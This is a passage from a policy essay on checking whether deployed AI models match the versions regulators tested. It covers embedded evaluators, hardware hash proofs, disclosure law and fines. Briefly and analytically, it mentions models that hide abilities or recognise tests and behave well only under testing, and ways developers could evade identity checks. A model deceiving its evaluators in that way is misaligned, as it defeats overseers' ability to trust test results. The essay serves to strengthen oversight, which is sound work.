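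The protocol also reveals the test questions to the developer, which is a drawback when testing for dangerous abilities. To hide which 400 of 2,000 questions count, the regulator has to reveal all 2,000, and the developer could use them to train its next model. The protocol would also miss a model that hides an ability from everyone, because its answers in the audit would match those it gives the public.

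### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside the company can check many things that outsiders can't see. With access to the training records, the evaluator could search them for a regulator's questions. They could also compare the system prompts and filters used in different countries and ask engineers why they differ. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version before release comes too late for some risks, since a model can cause harm inside the company during development.

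In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for companies to host several organisations that have no other significant business with the company, receive no payment that depends on their findings and keep full control of what they write. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

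The first arrangements are more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. There are limits on what the team may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment evaluations.

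NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but calls the evaluators credible and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. It is too early to say whether evaluators inside a company will find tuning. As long as access is voluntary, a company can end or narrow it when evaluators get close to something embarrassing.

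Regulators could make such access compulsory. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 to discuss what embedded evaluators should be able to see, and when a company may delay or redact parts of their reports (European Commission, *Call for participants*). It is also developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

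### Proving which model is running

Cryptography offers a more direct way to show that users get the model that passed. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. During the official test, the regulator would record the hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Once deployed, the model would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that can calculate the hash and sign a statement of what it has loaded. A regulator could then verify that a signed answer came from the tested model without seeing the weights.

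*KNOX* (2026) describes a test environment for regulators that checks the hash of every model in a system, including the model that judges whether the others have followed the rules.

The technology is close to practical use, but large AI services do not yet routinely run this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it was one to four years away and doubted whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) concluded that companies could comply with a requirement within two to three years by adapting equipment that cloud providers already have. Google, for example, rents out protected virtual machines but does not offer this protection to customers who use its Gemini models through its main AI service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warned that it may be difficult to identify model weights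 that a company has disguised.

Another approach, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove mathematically that it used a particular model while keeping the model secret. It has been far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that hardware proof fails if the developer controls the entire system that produces the signatures. A developer could also run the approved model on some servers and a different one on others, unless somebody checks the signatures that ordinary users receive. If the hash covers only the weights, a developer can change the system prompt or the filters in one country. Separate hashes for the weights, the prompt and the filters would show regulators which part differs. Even a perfect proof of identity would not help against a model that recognises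 tests, because the same weights can behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

### What the law could require

Car emissions law prohibits undisclosed devices that weaken exhaust cleaning in normal use, and legislators could write a similar rule for AI. It might forbid developers from giving a regulator a model that behaves materially differently from the one users get, or from building in a response to signs of a test, without disclosing it. The rule would have to allow disclosed differences because testers often ask for a version with fewer safeguards to find out what the model can do.

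The law could require developers to measure and report how differently their models behave when a prompt looks like a test. A ban on all test-dependent behaviour would go too far, since recent models recognise many tests without anyone having planned it. The law could reserve fines for concealment but require a correction even if nobody was at fault. Otherwise, developers might avoid looking for the problem.

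Deterrence also depends on the size of the fine. If tuning saves a developer €20 million and the regulator would catch it one time in five, a fine below €100 million leaves tuning profitable on average. If better tests raise the chance of detection to one in two, that threshold falls to €40 million.

A second rule could require developers to declare any regional differences in a model, its system prompt or its filters. The declaration would list the countries affected, describe and explain each difference, and state which configuration each regulator tested. California's SB 53 already requires disclosure of substantial modifications, as Ristea and Mavroudis note. Martino Lena proposes that developers remain free to make the choices behind their safety claims but list them publicly, including what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing.

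A declaration would help distinguish lawful adaptation, such as a declared filter that applies local law to all users in a country, from concealed tuning, such as a hidden filter that catches only the regulator's questions. Timing can also reveal tuning, for instance if a developer tightens safeguards a week before an inspection and relaxes them afterwards. A developer might declare that its safeguards are weaker in countries that do not test for a particular hazard. The weaker safeguards may be legal, but governments there would know about them and could respond.

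Regulators also need to tell one another what they find. Without revealing the secret questions, a shared incident notice could give the model's name and hash, the kind of failure, the conditions in which it occurred and the size of the gap. Without a reliable identifier such as a hash, the other regulators could not be sure their citizens were using the same model.

They could then agree that a developer must correct a confirmed fault in every participating country, as EU law required Apple to do within the EU. This would remove much of the benefit of building a separate version for each test, because a failure in one country would count in all of them. Governments could probably agree on this only for hazards they all recognise, such as help with biological weapons. On political content, a correction that one country requires may break another's rules. Governments would also need a deadline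 for settling disputes, or a single objection could delay a correction for years.

### Cost, secrecy and security

Judging the answers takes far more work than sending the prompts. In the example with 585 prompts to each version, people would have to read 1,170 answers. At five minutes each, that takes about 98 hours, and more if two people check every answer. Software is faster but makes more mistakes with the kinds of answers that matter. Embedded evaluators and secure hardware cost far more.

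Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report for the European Commission's research service, recommend reserving the most rigorous and expensive evaluations for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses. This spares small developers, but someone first has to measure each model's capability, and a developer may try to stay just below the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants independent assessors to check the classified American tests, concedes that these checks would add time and expense. It considers the cost manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have government contracts and technical staff. Few other countries have such centres, so smaller countries would probably have to share them.

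Developers also worry about trade secrets. Hardware proofs partly address this concern because the regulator never handles the weights. In an oblivious audit, the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size. Embedded evaluators see confidential material, so companies will want to review their reports before publication. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what the evaluators could not examine, even if they cannot see the evidence.

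Security is the hardest objection to answer. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that broad access to AI systems may conflict with keeping them secure. Each additional person who can reach a model's weights might steal or leak them, and a developer can't enforce safeguards on a stolen model. GovAI replies that evaluators who work inside the company can get deeper access under stronger security controls. That argument is persuasive for a small team that the company and its government trust, but much less so for inspectors from a dozen governments, some of them rivals, that would each like to know how the model works. Ordinary accounts and signed proofs of identity are more realistic for these inspectors because neither requires them to work on site.
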